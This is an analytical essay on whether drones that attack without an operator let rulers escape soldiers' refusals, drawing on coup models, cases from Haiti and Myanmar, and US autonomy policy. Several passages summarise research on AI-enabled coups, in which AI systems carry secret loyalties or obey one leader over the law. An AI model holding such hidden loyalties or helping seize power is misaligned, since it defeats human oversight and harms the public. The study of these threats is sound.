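People far from an event can still be swayed by what they see or hear of it. The officials in Berlin gave way after watching silent video from another city, although they saw a practical problem for their police more than a person to pity. Tunisian police gave up over a rumour about what a general had said to the president, a conversation none of them could have witnessed. Drone crews often share a base and presumably talk to one another, so refusal could spread among operators in much the same way if they heard that a few of their colleagues had refused.

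Taking away a drone operator's last chance to abort a strike could make refusal less likely to spread among crews. An operator who calls off a strike gives his colleagues an example to follow or at least to argue about. If his drone loses its link and finishes the attack alone, they never learn that he would have stopped it. The same change would not have helped Honecker, who needed thousands of people in the street to carry out his orders.

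## Whether a ruler gains from weapons that need no operator

A ruler who has seen other governments fall because their soldiers stood aside may want weapons that depend on fewer people. But he already has ways to make people obey him, and a weapon without an operator has its own dangers. Whether he gains depends on whether those dangers are smaller than the risk that an operator would refuse.

### Guards who can turn on the ruler

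A ruler needs an armed force to protect him from invaders and rebels, and a force strong enough to do that can also remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites research that counted 260 coups between 1919 and 2004. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

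An army can also betray a ruler by doing nothing while a crowd or a rebel force overthrows him. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies more because they might stand aside in this way than because they might stage a coup. A competent army often survives a change of government intact, so it has little motive to save the ruler.

McMahon and Slantchev think the usual account of the dilemma overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, a general who stays loyal keeps a position worth a fraction *b* of what ruling would be worth. If he attempts a coup, it succeeds with probability *p*, and he loses *c* whether or not it succeeds. He benefits from either choice only if the army then defeats the outside threat, which it does with probability *q*. Loyalty is therefore worth *qb* to him, and a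 coup is worth *qp* − *c*.

Their graphs use *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30. Suppose also that a coup would succeed 90 percent of the time (an invented figure). If the army would beat the enemy 80 percent of the time, loyalty is worth 0.20 to the general and a coup 0.42, so he rebels. Against a stronger enemy that the army would beat only 40 percent of the time, loyalty is worth 0.10 and a coup 0.06, so he stays loyal.

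A ruler facing a grave threat can therefore arm his generals more safely than one facing a moderate threat. Saddam Hussein relaxed his controls on the Iraqi army during the war with Iran, when the army was fighting for the state's survival. Muammar Qaddafi, who had himself taken power in a coup, faced only moderate foreign threats for most of his 42 years in power and deliberately kept Libya's army weak.

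In this model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always prevent a coup, though sometimes only by leaving the army too weak to fight well. He risks a coup when the generals know more than he does, because he may arm them for a large war and they may then find that the enemy is weak. McMahon and Slantchev add in their online *Appendix C* that officers have a reason to mislead him about the threat if the truth would bring restrictions. They also warn that a general who is loyal in wartime may turn against him once the enemy is beaten. A drone fleet bought for the war will probably still be there then.

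### Loyalty before drones

Rulers have had several ways to secure loyalty since long before drones. One is to recruit officers from groups that would lose from a change of government. Saddam Hussein drew heavily on Iraq's Sunni Arab minority for his security services. A ruler with no such group can create one by giving the army privileges. Hosni Mubarak let Egypt's armed forces run businesses, including one that made Jeep Wranglers, but the military did not keep him in power in 2011.

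Another method is to set up armed forces outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police. The political scientist Erica De Bruin calls this "counterbalancing". Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who do it, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, which also warns of possible downsides.

Foreign recruits have the advantage of knowing nobody in the crowd, but hired outsiders can have ambitions too. Machiavelli, whom McMahon and Slantchev quote at the start of their article, warned that an able mercenary captain will seek his own greatness and a poor one will ruin his employer "in the ordinary way".

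Some rulers share power instead. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that governments founded by rebels tend to last a very long time. They attribute this to deals between the leader and his commanders, who trust one another's promises because they fought together for years.

Many scholars think rulers choose loyal officers over competent ones and get worse armies as a result. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II* quotes the political scientist Theodore McLauchlin, who cites research finding that personalist rulers, who concentrate power in their own hands, tend to have ineffective armed forces. One theory holds that a ruler may prefer a less able officer because such an officer is worse at spotting when the enemy is weak and betrayal is safe.

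McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers gain by appointing incompetent generals. In their model, a competent general costs no more than an incompetent one, whereas weapons cost money, so a nervous ruler does better to hire the competent general and give him fewer weapons. Armies could then be ineffective because rulers deprive them of resources, as Qaddafi did, rather than because rulers promote incompetent officers. If so, the benefit of obedient machines is less obvious, because a ruler who denies his army tanks because he fears it may not want to give it autonomous drones either. He would have more reason to give the drones to his presidential guard.

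### Machines in place of guards

All of these methods require the ruler to keep somebody satisfied. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that machines could remove that need. A ruler does not have to pay a weapon, promote it or worry that it will stop supporting his policies. He might also use the weapons to frighten the powerful people whose support he would otherwise have to buy.

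Roff anticipates the objection that every government needs officials, who want something in return. She accepts that this has been true of all governments so far, but answers that no ruler has yet had a system of repression that didn't depend on people. She presents her argument as hypothetical and gives no case of a ruler who bought weapons for this reason.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the argument in more detail. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and the paper describes people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power. Sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to a single person could replace those people.

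They describe how this could happen without anyone announcing a plan. Tension with a rival country rises, and a government buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give them orders. The developers are in a hurry, so they train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots will then carry out illegal orders. The head of state would not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

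Forethought's April 2025 paper says that all this depends on artificial intelligence much more capable than what existed at the time. Its main concern is machines that replace soldiers completely. A drone that locks onto a truck and loses its link still needs a crew to launch it and a pilot to choose the truck. Such a drone gives a ruler only a small part of what the paper describes, and he might be able to get most of the rest from remote control.

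### How few operators a ruler needs

A reader commenting on Roff's essay pointed out that riot-control robots could help a ruler even if people still had to supervise them. The ruler would need fewer people, and they could work in a few central places where digital records would show what each of them did. A small number of armed loyalists could watch many unarmed operators.

China's leaders wanted General Xu to send 15,000 soldiers into Beijing. If, hypothetically, only 2 percent of such a force would obey every order, that would be 300 people, far too few to take control of a capital on foot. But if each drone needed one operator at a time, 300 operators working in three shifts could keep 100 drones flying around the clock. A ruler who could identify those 300 would gain little from weapons that need no operator.

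The link also lets a ruler check on his operators. A commander can watch the live video to see whether an operator is really looking for the target, and an investigator can check the recording later. If the ruler switches the link off, he no longer has to worry about the operator's conscience, but he loses his view of the strike.

Remote control also has a weakness, because it makes each operator more important. If 30 of the 300 operators refuse together, the ruler loses a tenth of his drones at once. The whole group might also start to bargain with him, as palace guards have often done. He may still want fallback autonomy as insurance against the loyalists, but it adds much less than it would if he were replacing 15,000 reluctant conscripts.

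### Losing the power to call it off

The political scientist Peter Feaver called a related problem with nuclear weapons the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give a proper order and never to go off without one. Measures that help with one goal tend to hurt the other. For example, a lock that needs a code prevents unauthorised use, but it may stop a legitimate launch if the people with the code are dead.

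Fallback autonomy favours "always", because the drone attacks even if the operator has second thoughts, but it also attacks if the ruler does. In Leipzig, for example, the interior minister agreed at the last moment to let the march go ahead, and in Moscow the Soviet defence minister called off the attack on the White House. Neither could have stopped drones that were already searching for targets with their radios off. A ruler might also learn too late that his drones are about to hit a foreign embassy or his own troops.

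Soldiers' refusal can also protect a ruler. In Moscow in 1991, officers defied coup plotters and helped return President Gorbachev to office, though only briefly. A plotter today still has to persuade soldiers to join him. Forethought notes that armies in established democracies rarely attempt coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A general with weapons that could be used by anyone at the controls would need to persuade fewer people.

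An outsider might also take control of the weapons. Forethought describes a coup in which someone hacks into many military systems at once, disabling some and using others. If most of the weapons share the same software, one flaw could expose all of them. Nobody can take over an army of human soldiers that way. Forethought does not think current systems are autonomous or widespread enough for such a coup, but the danger grows as a ruler replaces more people.

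### The people who make the software

A ruler who no longer needs operators depends more on the people who write, install and update the software. They decide what counts as a target and whose commands the weapon accepts. A programmer who objects might be able to stop every strike, not just the one that an operator can stop by refusing.

Forethought worries most about developers who do this in secret. It describes AI systems with "secret loyalties", which appear to serve the army but would obey someone else when called on. The head of an AI company might build such a loyalty into a system used to develop other systems, which would pass it on until it reached the army's weapons. Forethought says it would currently be very hard to do this to a prominent system without anyone noticing, but expects it to become easier as AI does more of the work of building AI.

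They recommend that armies use systems from several independent developers and that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup. The first measure would help a ruler who fears a disloyal supplier, although it would also give him more suppliers who might be disloyal. The second would defeat his purpose if he wanted an army that answers only to him.

Suppliers can also refuse openly, as a dispute in the United States showed in 2026. In January, according to WFMD, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for unrestricted use of the AI company Anthropic's models "for all lawful purposes". The company refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive explained why. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*,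 said that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that without proper oversight the weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgment that professional troops show every day.

Amodei did not object to every weapon that can attack without a link. He called partially autonomous weapons "like those used today in Ukraine" vital to the defence of democracy, and defined fully autonomous ones as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. On that definition, a drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked would seem acceptable, but one that searches an area alone would not. According to Fortune (2026), he also said the company was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons, and acknowledged that a private company could not be the one to settle such questions in the long run.

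The government punished the refusal. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The court called the record justifying these actions "slim". In August, the judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views, and she struck down one of two designations, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

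A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which rests on a different law, by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

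The appeals court's reasoning shows how a government can come to distrust software much as it might distrust soldiers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. In September the majority took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A ruler who automates his army to avoid disobedience could come to worry about the same thing from his suppliers.

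It is less clear how much a supplier's refusal can prevent. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which may discourage others from refusing. Amodei also promised to help the department move smoothly to another provider if it dropped Anthropic. Someone else may therefore do the job, as when an operator refuses. Replacing a supplier probably takes longer than replacing an operator, but a government has that time if it's building an arsenal rather than chasing a truck. Many companies can also make simple target-lock software, so no single company could withhold it for long.

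### The ruler's choice in figures

A small model with invented figures can combine these considerations. It covers only the ruler's interests, so it includes the people he kills only if their deaths cause him trouble.

Suppose nobody is jamming the link, and the ruler can either keep it or switch it off at launch. A successful strike is worth *V* to him. With the link on, the operator refuses with probability *r*. The ruler then loses the strike and suffers a further loss *R* from other people finding out that someone refused. On average he gets *V* − *r*(*V* + *R*).

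With the link off, nobody can refuse. But with probability *e* the strike turns out to be one he needed to call off, which costs him *E*, and with probability *h* someone hijacks the weapon, which costs him *H*. On average he gets *V* − *eE* − *hH*. For simplicity, the model assumes that a live link would have prevented both of these. Switching it off therefore pays when

*r*(*V* + *R*) > *eE* + *hH*.

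Let *V* = 10, *R* = 40, *e* = 0.05, *E* = 60, *h* = 0.01 and *H* = 300. The table starts from these values and changes one or two at a time.

| Case | Expected cost of refusal | Expected cost of no link | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator in ten refuses (*r* = 0.1) | 5 | 6 | Keeps the link |
| One in five refuses (*r* = 0.2) | 10 | 6 | Switches it off |
| One in five refuses, and hijacking is likelier (*h* = 0.03) | 10 | 12 | Keeps the link |
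| Hand-picked operators (*r* = 0.05) | 2.5 | 6 | Keeps the link |
| One in five refuses, but few people hear of it (*R* = 5) | 3 | 6 | Keeps the link |

With the original values, the ruler is indifferent between the two kinds of weapon when 12 percent of operators refuse. If hijacking is three times as likely, the break-even rate rises to 24 percent. Refusal and hijacking may well become more likely together, because a government unpopular enough for one operator in five to refuse probably has unhappy technicians too. In Madagascar, the unit that turned on the president consisted of administrative and technical officers.

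The last row shows how much the ruler's gain depends on publicity. A refusal that prevents only one strike is a minor loss to him. He gains most from removing the operator if he fears that one refusal will lead to others. At *R* = 5, switching off the link is worthwhile only if more than 40 percent of operators would refuse.

He could easily misjudge these risks. He may be familiar with operators' refusals, while hijacking may never have happened in his country. If he treats *h* as zero, the expected loss from having no link falls to 3, and he switches the link off even when only one operator in ten refuses. Rulers could therefore adopt such weapons even when doing so makes them less safe.

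### Jamming or mistrust

Once an enemy has jammed the link, the ruler can no longer choose to keep it. A drone with a fail-safe default is then worth nothing to him, while one with fallback autonomy is worth *V* − *eE* − *hH*, or 4 with the original values. The chance of refusal, *r*, does not affect this comparison, so buying drones with fallback autonomy is, by itself, weak evidence about whether a government distrusts its operators.

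A drone's design could be stronger evidence of why a government bought it. Jamming is no reason to take the abort away from an operator whose link still works. If a government bought drones that let a commander lock the operator out while the video was still coming through, mistrust of operators would be a much better explanation than jamming. The VGI-9 used in Ukraine, by contrast, lets its pilot make corrections until the link fails.

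An army that only wants to beat jamming should also be willing to use optical fibre at short range, as Ukraine does. A government that chose operatorless weapons even where fibre would work would need to explain why. Its reason might still be innocent, since crews can hide more easily if they don't transmit, and an army may be short of trained pilots.

It would also help to know which units receive the weapons, and when. If they go to brigades at the front soon after the enemy improves its jammers, the military explanation is probably enough. That explanation is not enough if they go first to a presidential guard in a year when soldiers have refused orders and no foreign enemy is jamming anything.

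By these tests, the evidence from Ukraine points strongly to jamming. That fits McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which a government should have least to fear from its own army when the country is fighting for survival. It also makes Ukraine a poor place to look for the other motive. The political scientist Michael Horowitz made a similar point about the whole debate in *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (CNAS, 2016), warning that a focus on wealthy democracies such as the United States could miss important trends. A ruler in Qaddafi's position, with no strong foreign enemy and good reason to fear his officers, would be a much better test.

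The dispute over Anthropic also leaves the American government's motive unclear. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said in February that the department did not want to use artificial intelligence to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. That is hard to reconcile with the department's refusal to accept a contract ruling them out, but it may have objected to limits on principle or wanted to keep its options open. Nothing in the public argument suggests that it was worried about American soldiers refusing orders.

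The best evidence would be a record of what rulers and their advisers said in private when they chose the weapons. A ruler who distrusted his army would have good reason to cite the risk of jamming in public and hide his distrust. Such records sometimes come out, but it can take a long time. The video of General Xu's trial appeared 35 years after the court sentenced him.

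## Whether fallback autonomy helps a government repress its own population

A serious objection to the idea that fallback autonomy helps with repression is that weapons used at home may rarely lose their link. Armies want weapons that can finish an attack alone because the enemy jams the link at the front. Within its own borders, a government usually does the jamming. It decides who may use which radio frequencies, its police can seize a jammer, and protesters seldom have one. If the link hardly ever fails, a drone with fallback autonomy will hardly ever attack alone, and its operator can still refuse.

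Events in Myanmar, where the army has been fighting a civil war since it overthrew the elected government in 2021, mostly support the objection. ACLED, which tracks political violence, reports in *The war from the sky* (2025) that the army has jammers at almost all its major bases, some with a range of 1,000 metres. The rebels mostly fly modified commercial drones. When these lose their link, they crash, fly home or hover until the battery runs out. One small group went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones. If jamming is the reason to want fallback autonomy, the rebels have more reason to want it than the army does.

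A drone that can't attack on its own may still be dangerous when it loses its link. In November 2023 the army jammed a rebel drone carrying a bomb, and the drone crashed into a monastery and injured a novice monk.

### When the government loses its own link

Some insurgents can jam drones. In September 2026 the Arakan Army, one of the strongest rebel forces in Myanmar, used electronic warfare to bring down army drones near a besieged base, according to local military sources in Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. Most rebel groups are less well equipped, and an NDTV opinion article, *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar*, describes them as short of jammers. It also relays a finding that the army has fitted some drones with European anti-jamming navigation equipment, which suggests that the army expects interference. This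 equipment helps a drone work out where it is, but that does not mean the drone can choose a target.

Protesters could in principle jam police drones too. But a movement able to do that across a city would be unusually well organised, and the government would probably already be treating it as an insurgency.

A government can also cut its own link by accident. Jammers may interfere with the drones of the side using them, as Ukraine has found, and ACLED suggests that Myanmar's rebels might make the army's drones less effective by pushing the army to jam more often. Shutting down the mobile network during protests could similarly affect any drone that sends its video over that network. But the government chooses when to shut the network down, and it can use drones with a separate radio or satellite link. If its drones attacked autonomously during a shutdown it had ordered, it could hardly call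 the lost link an accident.

### Armed drones at home

Haiti is the case closest to policing. Early in 2026 gangs controlled about 90 percent of the capital, Port-au-Prince, according to a UN estimate in Africanews' *Haiti* (2026). Since March 2025 a task force created by the prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, has attacked the gangs with small explosive drones, helped by the private military company Vectus Global. By 21 January 2026 the strikes had killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026). The organisation knows of nowhere else where law enforcement has repeatedly used drones of this kind.

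People fly these drones the whole way. Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026) describes pilots wearing goggles that show the drone's view until it explodes. The company has almost 200 foreign contractors, who work with some Haitian police. One source told the newspaper they keep out of sight and spend most of their time in a hotel that no longer takes guests. Neither Il Post nor Human Rights Watch reports that any of them refused a strike, although a group this secretive could probably keep a refusal quiet.

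As foreigners, the contractors may also be less likely to refuse. On 20 September 2025 a drone exploded near a sports complex where a gang leader was about to give presents to local children. It killed ten people who did not belong to the gang, nine of them children aged 3 to 12. The pilot had a live picture, but he may not have seen the children, or he may have seen them and attacked anyway.

Nobody knows how many of the dead in Haiti were bystanders. Human Rights Watch's data include 17 children and 43 adults whom sources described as outside the gangs, together about 5 percent of those killed. The UN found that more than 16 percent of the people killed or injured in security operations from July to September 2026 had no gang links, according to Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Plus de 1 100 morts en Haïti en trois mois, selon l'ONU* (2026), but that figure covers ground operations as well as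 drones. Relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. All these counts depend on somebody's judgment of who belonged to a gang, and a drone searching alone would also have to distinguish gang members from bystanders.

Myanmar is a better test of whether a government replaces unreliable soldiers with drones. ACLED says that the army's morale is low, that its soldiers often desert in combat, and that drones help make up for its shortage of troops. The army formed a dedicated drone unit in 2024 after getting training support from China and Russia. But it was also short of foreign currency for jet fuel, which would have made cheap drones attractive even if every soldier were loyal. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 570 army drone strikes, which killed at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians. ACLED mentions no refusal by a drone crew.

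There is little sign of autonomy in Myanmar either. ACLED describes no software that picks targets for the army's explosive drones. It writes that they "hover, identify targets, and then launch their own attacks", but this is probably a loose description of what the pilots do, since the sentence contrasts them with reconnaissance drones that find targets for artillery and aircraft.

The army has also made heavy use of aircraft with soldiers on board. ACLED recorded two incidents involving paramotors, which are paragliders with an engine, in 2024 and 353 in 2025, according to The Guardian (2026). In October 2025 a paramotor dropped two shells on a candlelight vigil against the coming election and killed at least 24 people, as reported in The Independent's *Myanmar military using paramotors and gyrocopters for aerial attacks on civilians*. Crews drop such shells by hand, and some pilots cut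 the engine to glide in silently. The attack on the vigil counts against the view that a ruler needs autonomous weapons to kill a crowd, because the attackers flew directly over their victims and still dropped the shells.

The Myanmar army has also sped up its air strikes without handing the decision to software. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar's military capitalizes on foreign support* (2025) reports that the army now lets lower-ranking officers authorise pre-emptive strikes. This predelegates authority to a person, who can still decide against a strike.

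Much less is known about Ethiopia. Government forces have been fighting rebels in the Amhara and Tigray regions since September 2026, and have used a large supply of drones to gain a decisive advantage, according to AFP's *Drone strikes in Ethiopia kill at least 25*. Witnesses cited in allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) say strikes on 20 October killed schoolchildren in Amhara and civilians in Tigray. Nine days later, drones hit a camp for displaced people in Amhara and killed at least 15. Three people told Reuters there was no fighting in the area, according to IBTimes UK's *Newborn Among 15 Killed in Repeated Drone Strikes on Ethiopian Camp*.

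Nobody has claimed the attack on the camp, and The Rio Times' *Ethiopia Drone Strikes Raise Civilian Alarm* (2026) had found no government statement about it by 25 November. Residents said drones struck at least five times, about 15 minutes apart. If they are right, the attack lasted around an hour, and anyone watching the video had time to see what the first strike had done. But it is unclear who flew the drones, whether anyone refused, or whether software chose the targets.

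Human Rights Watch has also documented attacks on civilians with small armed drones in Sudan's war. The attacks alone are not evidence that anyone there let a drone choose its own targets.

### Killing a man, fighting a gang and clearing a square

Repression involves different tasks, and a weapon without a link would suit some of them better than others.

| Task | People needed for the attack | Could a weapon without a link find the right target? | What killing leaves undone |
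|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a named opponent | A handful, plus those who find him | Only if it can recognise him or he is where planners expect | Dealing with his supporters |
| Strike an armed group | Perhaps dozens or hundreds | Poorly, if fighters live among residents | Holding the territory |
| Control a crowd | Few to kill, often thousands to clear the streets | It may find a crowd, but not tell who in it is violent | Arrests, guards and a lasting presence |

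A government that wants to kill one opponent needs only a few people, whom it can pick for loyalty. Finding him is harder. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) points out that data from phone masts do not give an exact position and cannot establish who is carrying the phone. A drone sent to an address may therefore kill his brother or a neighbour if it has no live link. An operator can at least check who is there, so the government has its own reasons to keep the link. It may also prefer to arrest him so that it can question him about his associates.

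Fallback autonomy has the clearest military use against an armed group that holds territory, because police cannot simply drive in and the group may have jammers. But the group's fighters may look like everyone else. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argued that telling a fighter from a civilian can depend on tone of voice or facial expression. A government that does not mind killing residents may not care about the difference, although indiscriminate strikes could bring the group new recruits.

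Killing fighters also does not restore government control of an area. A UN panel counted 3,165 deaths from armed violence in Haiti between October 2025 and April 2026 and attributed 65 percent of them to security operations, according to Infobae's *El informe de la ONU sobre Haití* (2026). But Radio Télévision Caraibes reports that by the third quarter of 2026 gang members were drifting back into districts that security forces had cleared earlier in the year. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police capture an important mountain checkpoint, but he doubted that the police and soldiers had enough people to hold the districts they had recently taken. The title of The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, 'human waves'* (2025) suggests that Myanmar's army regained ground in 2025 by using drones together with massed infantry.

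A weapon's inability to tell people apart may not limit its use against a crowd. Malinowski's imaginary drone, which fires on any gathering of more than five people, would not have to distinguish violent people from peaceful ones, or even protesters from bystanders. A ruler who is willing to kill anyone in the square needs much less capable software than one who wants to kill a particular man. Soldiers have also done rulers the most damage by refusing to act against crowds. But a government is least likely to lose its link over its own capital, so fallback autonomy would rarely take effect there unless the ruler deliberately switched off the link and gave up the power to call off the attack.

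A ruler who uses drones to clear a square still has to govern the city. In Myanmar, security forces have killed more than 8,000 civilians since 2021 and arrested more than 31,000 people, according to a monitoring group cited in AP's *Investigators say Myanmar's military has escalated airstrikes against civilians* (2026). That is nearly four arrests for every death. Drones don't make arrests or guard prisoners, so the government still needs people for those jobs, and they can also refuse.

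A ruler whose weapons need no operators would still need other helpers, but they may be less willing to refuse orders if he can kill a crowd without them. A prison guard who expects the government to fall has a reason to treat his prisoners kindly or stay at home. He has more reason to keep working if he thinks no crowd can bring it down. This is an inference, and the events in Haiti and Myanmar don't test it, because people were at the controls.

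### Police and the right to protest

In a 2025 report, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argue that autonomous weapons would be incompatible with the right of peaceful assembly. They start from the rules for police, who may use force only when it is necessary and in proportion to the threat, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Police may never use firearms to disperse a non-violent crowd, and may use them against a violent one only if less dangerous methods will not work.

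To follow these rules, an officer has to understand what he is looking at. Pushing and shoving does not make a protest violent. Protesters may wear helmets or gas masks, or carry fake weapons to make a point. Someone throwing a punch may be defending himself against a counter-protester. Human Rights Watch doubts that software could tell these cases apart in a crowded street, and notes that a machine could not calm people by talking to them.

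The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, reached a similar conclusion in 2020. It said fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force on protesters without meaningful human intervention after deployment "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". Two UN special rapporteurs, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, had written in 2016 that officers at a protest should stay personally in control of the release of force.

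A drone that searches a crowd for targets on its own would plainly fail both tests. A drone that loses its link after an operator has marked someone is a less clear case, because a person did intervene. But the last few seconds probably matter more in policing than in war. An enemy truck is usually still a lawful target ten seconds after the pilot loses contact, but a man who was aiming a gun at bystanders may have dropped it by then, in which case the police no longer have a lawful reason to kill him. Human Rights Watch made a related point in 2016, warning that a commander might be unable to prevent an unlawful attack because communications had broken down.

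The legal argument is stronger than the organisation's predictions about technology. The organisation thinks software is unlikely ever to interpret people as well as a person does, which could be wrong. It also acknowledges that human police violate the same rights, sometimes egregiously, as its own findings from Haiti show. The worry about mistaken identity matters most to a government trying to obey the law. A ruler who wants to frighten everyone may not mind if his drones hit peaceful protesters, and may even prefer it.

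### If protesters stop expecting a refusal

Human Rights Watch argues that the mere existence of weapons without operators would probably deter people from protesting. It quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they seldom carried it out. Neither cites a study that tests these claims.

The reasoning is plausible, because people deciding whether to march may think about what the soldiers will do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people want to protest and think there is a 40 percent chance that the government will order its forces to fire. If they also think there is a 75 percent chance that the soldiers would refuse, they face a 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 percent, chance of shooting. If they think the chance of refusal is only 25 percent, the risk rises to 30 percent. Suppose also that the highest risk each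 person will accept is spread evenly between 0 and 50 percent. Then, before any shots are fired, 80,000 people march in the first case and 40,000 in the second.

The smaller crowd would also be easier to suppress. In Leipzig and Moscow, the men in charge gave way partly because so many people had turned out. If half the protesters had stayed home, even human soldiers might have been more willing to act against the rest.

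People's beliefs about the weapons matter more here than how the weapons work. A false story that drones need no operator might help to keep a government in power, much as a Tunisian blogger's false story about a general helped to bring one down. Few protesters will know what a drone overhead does when it loses its link, and they may be just as frightened of one with a pilot. Residents of Port-au-Prince told Human Rights Watch that drones were a constant source of terror, and some were afraid to leave their homes, even though people steer every drone described there. Fallback autonomy would add to this fear only if people had been counting on the pilots to hold back.

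A survey experiment could test part of the idea. Researchers could tell some people that the police have drones that need an operator's approval to fire, tell others that the drones can fire without approval, and ask both groups whether they would join a protest. As with the poll of American troops, the answers might not predict what people would do.

Fear can also push people to fight instead of staying at home. NDTV describes many of Myanmar's rebels as former urban protesters who fled to the jungle and the borderlands after the army crushed their demonstrations. The army controlled the airwaves in the streets where they protested, but its crackdown turned some of them into armed opponents, and a few rebel forces can now jam its drones.

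## Rules and designs that keep a person able to stop the strike

From 2012 to 2023, the United States had a written rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, such as armed drones. If communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon could not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule appeared in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09.

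Under the rule, a drone could finish its attack on a truck that its pilot had marked, or fly on to a refinery that an operator had selected before launch, but it could not start looking for trucks on its own. The rule required a person to confirm the target, but did not require that anyone be able to abort the strike afterward. A weapon that did not meet the rule could still proceed if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding.

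The next version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits the clause. Scharre reads the new wording as making clear that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through the senior review. A drone that begins to search when jammed has such a mode, so it should still need approval even if a pilot normally steers it. But designers no longer have a plain rule about what a weapon must not do when it loses its link. The three officials decide case by case, and their checklist mentions no particular response to a lost link.

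Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He added that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to ease such weapons into the arsenal, which could be true even if the revision was not a major change.

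The 2023 version requires a weapon to stay within a geographic area as well as a time limit, whereas the 2012 version limited only how long an attack could last. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the 2023 version gives no figures. The limits only have to match what commanders and operators intend, so a commander could set them at a week and a whole province.

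The directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons from the senior review if they defend bases, vehicles or ships against objects such as missiles and aircraft. It does not forbid weapons that choose people as targets, but they need the review.

The directive also treats force as unintended only if commanders or operators did not mean to use it on those people or objects, or if it harms bystanders more than they and the law accept. If a commander means to fire on a crowd and the weapon does so, it has worked as intended. The duty to obey the law of war still applies, but the directive does much more to prevent weapons from acting against a commander's intent than to protect people from what a commander intends.

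Human Rights Watch (2023) found further gaps. In 2019 a Defense Department spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and in 2023 an official would not comment on individual weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need if a single senior official requests it. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. No government-wide American policy covers autonomous weapons used by the police, border guards or the CIA, so the rules are weakest for the agencies where an operator's refusal would matter most within the country.

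Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, correctly includes the words "No Human-in-the-Loop Required" in his full title. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how to approve weapons that attack without further human action.

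### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) quotes the president's memorandum as seeking to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and doubts that 90 days is enough time to study the risks.

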